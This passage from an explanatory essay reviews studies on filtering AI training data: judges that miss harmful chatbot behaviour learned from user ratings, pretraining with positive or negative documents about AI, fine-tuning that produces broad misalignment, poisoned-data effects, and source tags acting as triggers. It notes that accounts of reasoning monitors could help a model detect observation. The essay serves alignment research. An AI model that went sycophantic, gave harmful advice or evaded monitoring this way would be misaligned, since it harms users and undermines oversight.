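In that setting, the judge missed the subtler behaviour, and it made similar mistakes with the chatbot's advice on harmful choices. In the other two settings, it recognised and removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still become harmful by learning from borderline cases that the judge had passed. A slightly too sympathetic reply may be acceptable on its own, but the users' ratings kept selecting such replies. The harm came from these ratings, which the filter left in place. Askin and colleagues found much the same in distillation, where discarding misaligned answers made no real difference even though their filter was stricter than their test for misalignment.

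A developer might not have noticed that the filter had failed, because the harmful chatbots often did about as well as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety data, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data in some runs, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. A developer who retrained a model on this mix and tested it with the wrong questions would therefore have approved the data.

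The simulated users limit what one can conclude. Williams and colleagues designed the settings to reward harmful behaviour, and they concede that the setting about harmful choices was unrealistic. Real users might punish some of this behaviour. But a one-off audit would still have missed it, because the chatbot wrote each round's conversations only after the previous round of training.

### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

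Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices more by adding documents about AI behaving well than by filtering out text about AI. They also trained a model with both changes. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option, before and after the same fine-tuning and preference training.

| Pretraining data | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% |
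| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Unfiltered, with positive documents | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Filtered, with positive documents | 4.2% | 10.6% |

Before later training, the filter lowered the rate by about 14 points on its own but by only 5 when the corpus included the positive documents. After later training, that 5-point reduction shrank to less than 2. When the researchers tested the finished models without a system prompt, the filtered version was slightly worse (15.6% against 13.2%). Each model was trained only once, so differences this small may be chance.

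The positive documents had an advantage because the researchers wrote them about the same situations that appear in the test. But they also worked on questions about other situations, where the rate before later training fell from 40% to 6%, compared with 22% for filtering. Stories in which a friendly AI accompanies the hero helped much less than short, direct accounts of an AI facing a serious choice.

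Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the positive documents, the AI considers the harmful option and rejects it. A model trained on the filtered corpus has read almost nothing about AI in such situations. This seems to have affected its results on a personality test. Before later training, it scored higher than the unfiltered model for narcissism, psychopathy and a willingness to manipulate people. The researchers suspect that it answered closer to random because it had little idea how an AI would behave. The filter would have seemed to backfire if this had been the only test.

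The researchers made the filter broad enough to catch all 230 documents that they had labelled as showing AI or other intelligent beings in conflict with humans, and accepted many false alarms in return. It caught, for example, part of a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a course on networking. Unlike Longpre and colleagues, the researchers replaced the removed documents with extra copies of ones they had kept. The false alarms did little harm, as the finished models averaged 48% on general tests with the filter and 49% without it. The positive documents lowered the average more, by 2 to 4 points.

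Timing mattered too. In some versions, the researchers added documents about AI behaving badly, either throughout pretraining or only near the end.

| When they added the negative documents | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Only in the last tenth or so | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Only in the last 1% | 73.5% | 47.5% |

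Leaving out these documents would have been right for a developer who planned to use them late but wrong for one who planned to use them throughout, at least if both meant to train the model further. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target, as in the 4chan experiment. They haven't tested this explanation, and the model trained on the documents throughout was also given about ten times as many.

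Cleaning the pretraining data also did not protect models against bad fine-tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned four of their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. All four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on the filtered corpus and the one trained on positive documents.

### Why specialist knowledge is easier to remove

Supporters of filtering can reply that these results depend on what the developer measures, how training continues and what data replaces the text that was removed. The toxicity filters did reduce toxic output. A company might accept a model that is worse at recognising insults if it will write children's stories, but not if it will moderate comments. The 4chan posts helped only developers who later corrected the model, and mainly those who used steering or preference training.

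Filters for specialist knowledge avoid most of these problems. O'Brien and colleagues removed much of their models' knowledge of dangerous biology with almost no loss in other abilities, and the effect lasted through a good deal of further training. This may be partly because the developer wants the model to lose the whole subject. Few developers need a chatbot that can recognise a sound method for making a virus more infectious, whereas a chatbot should be able to recognise insults without using them, so removing insults from its training data takes away something it needs.

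Later training on ordinary conversations is less likely to restore technical knowledge that filtering removed than to change a disposition. Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering some text about AI. For example, detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning provide something closer to technical knowledge than to a disposition, and might help the model detect when someone is watching.

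No filter catches everything, and what it misses may matter more for a model's behaviour than for its knowledge. If a few biology papers get past the filter, the model will probably know a little more biology. But when Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of the examples from a set of bad advice, the model became more misaligned, because they had removed the least influential examples. Clean examples can also strengthen the effect of bad ones. In the fixed-size datasets that Clarke and colleagues mixed, the effect was strongest at intermediate shares of bad data. A developer who replaces some of the bad examples with similar clean ones could therefore, in principle, make the data more harmful.

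Clarke and colleagues did not test a filter. They built their datasets to show the effect, so it may be rare in practice. They suggest that, before combining data from several sources, developers remove or standardise features that reveal the source, such as templates and tags, because these could act as triggers. They have not tested this suggestion either.
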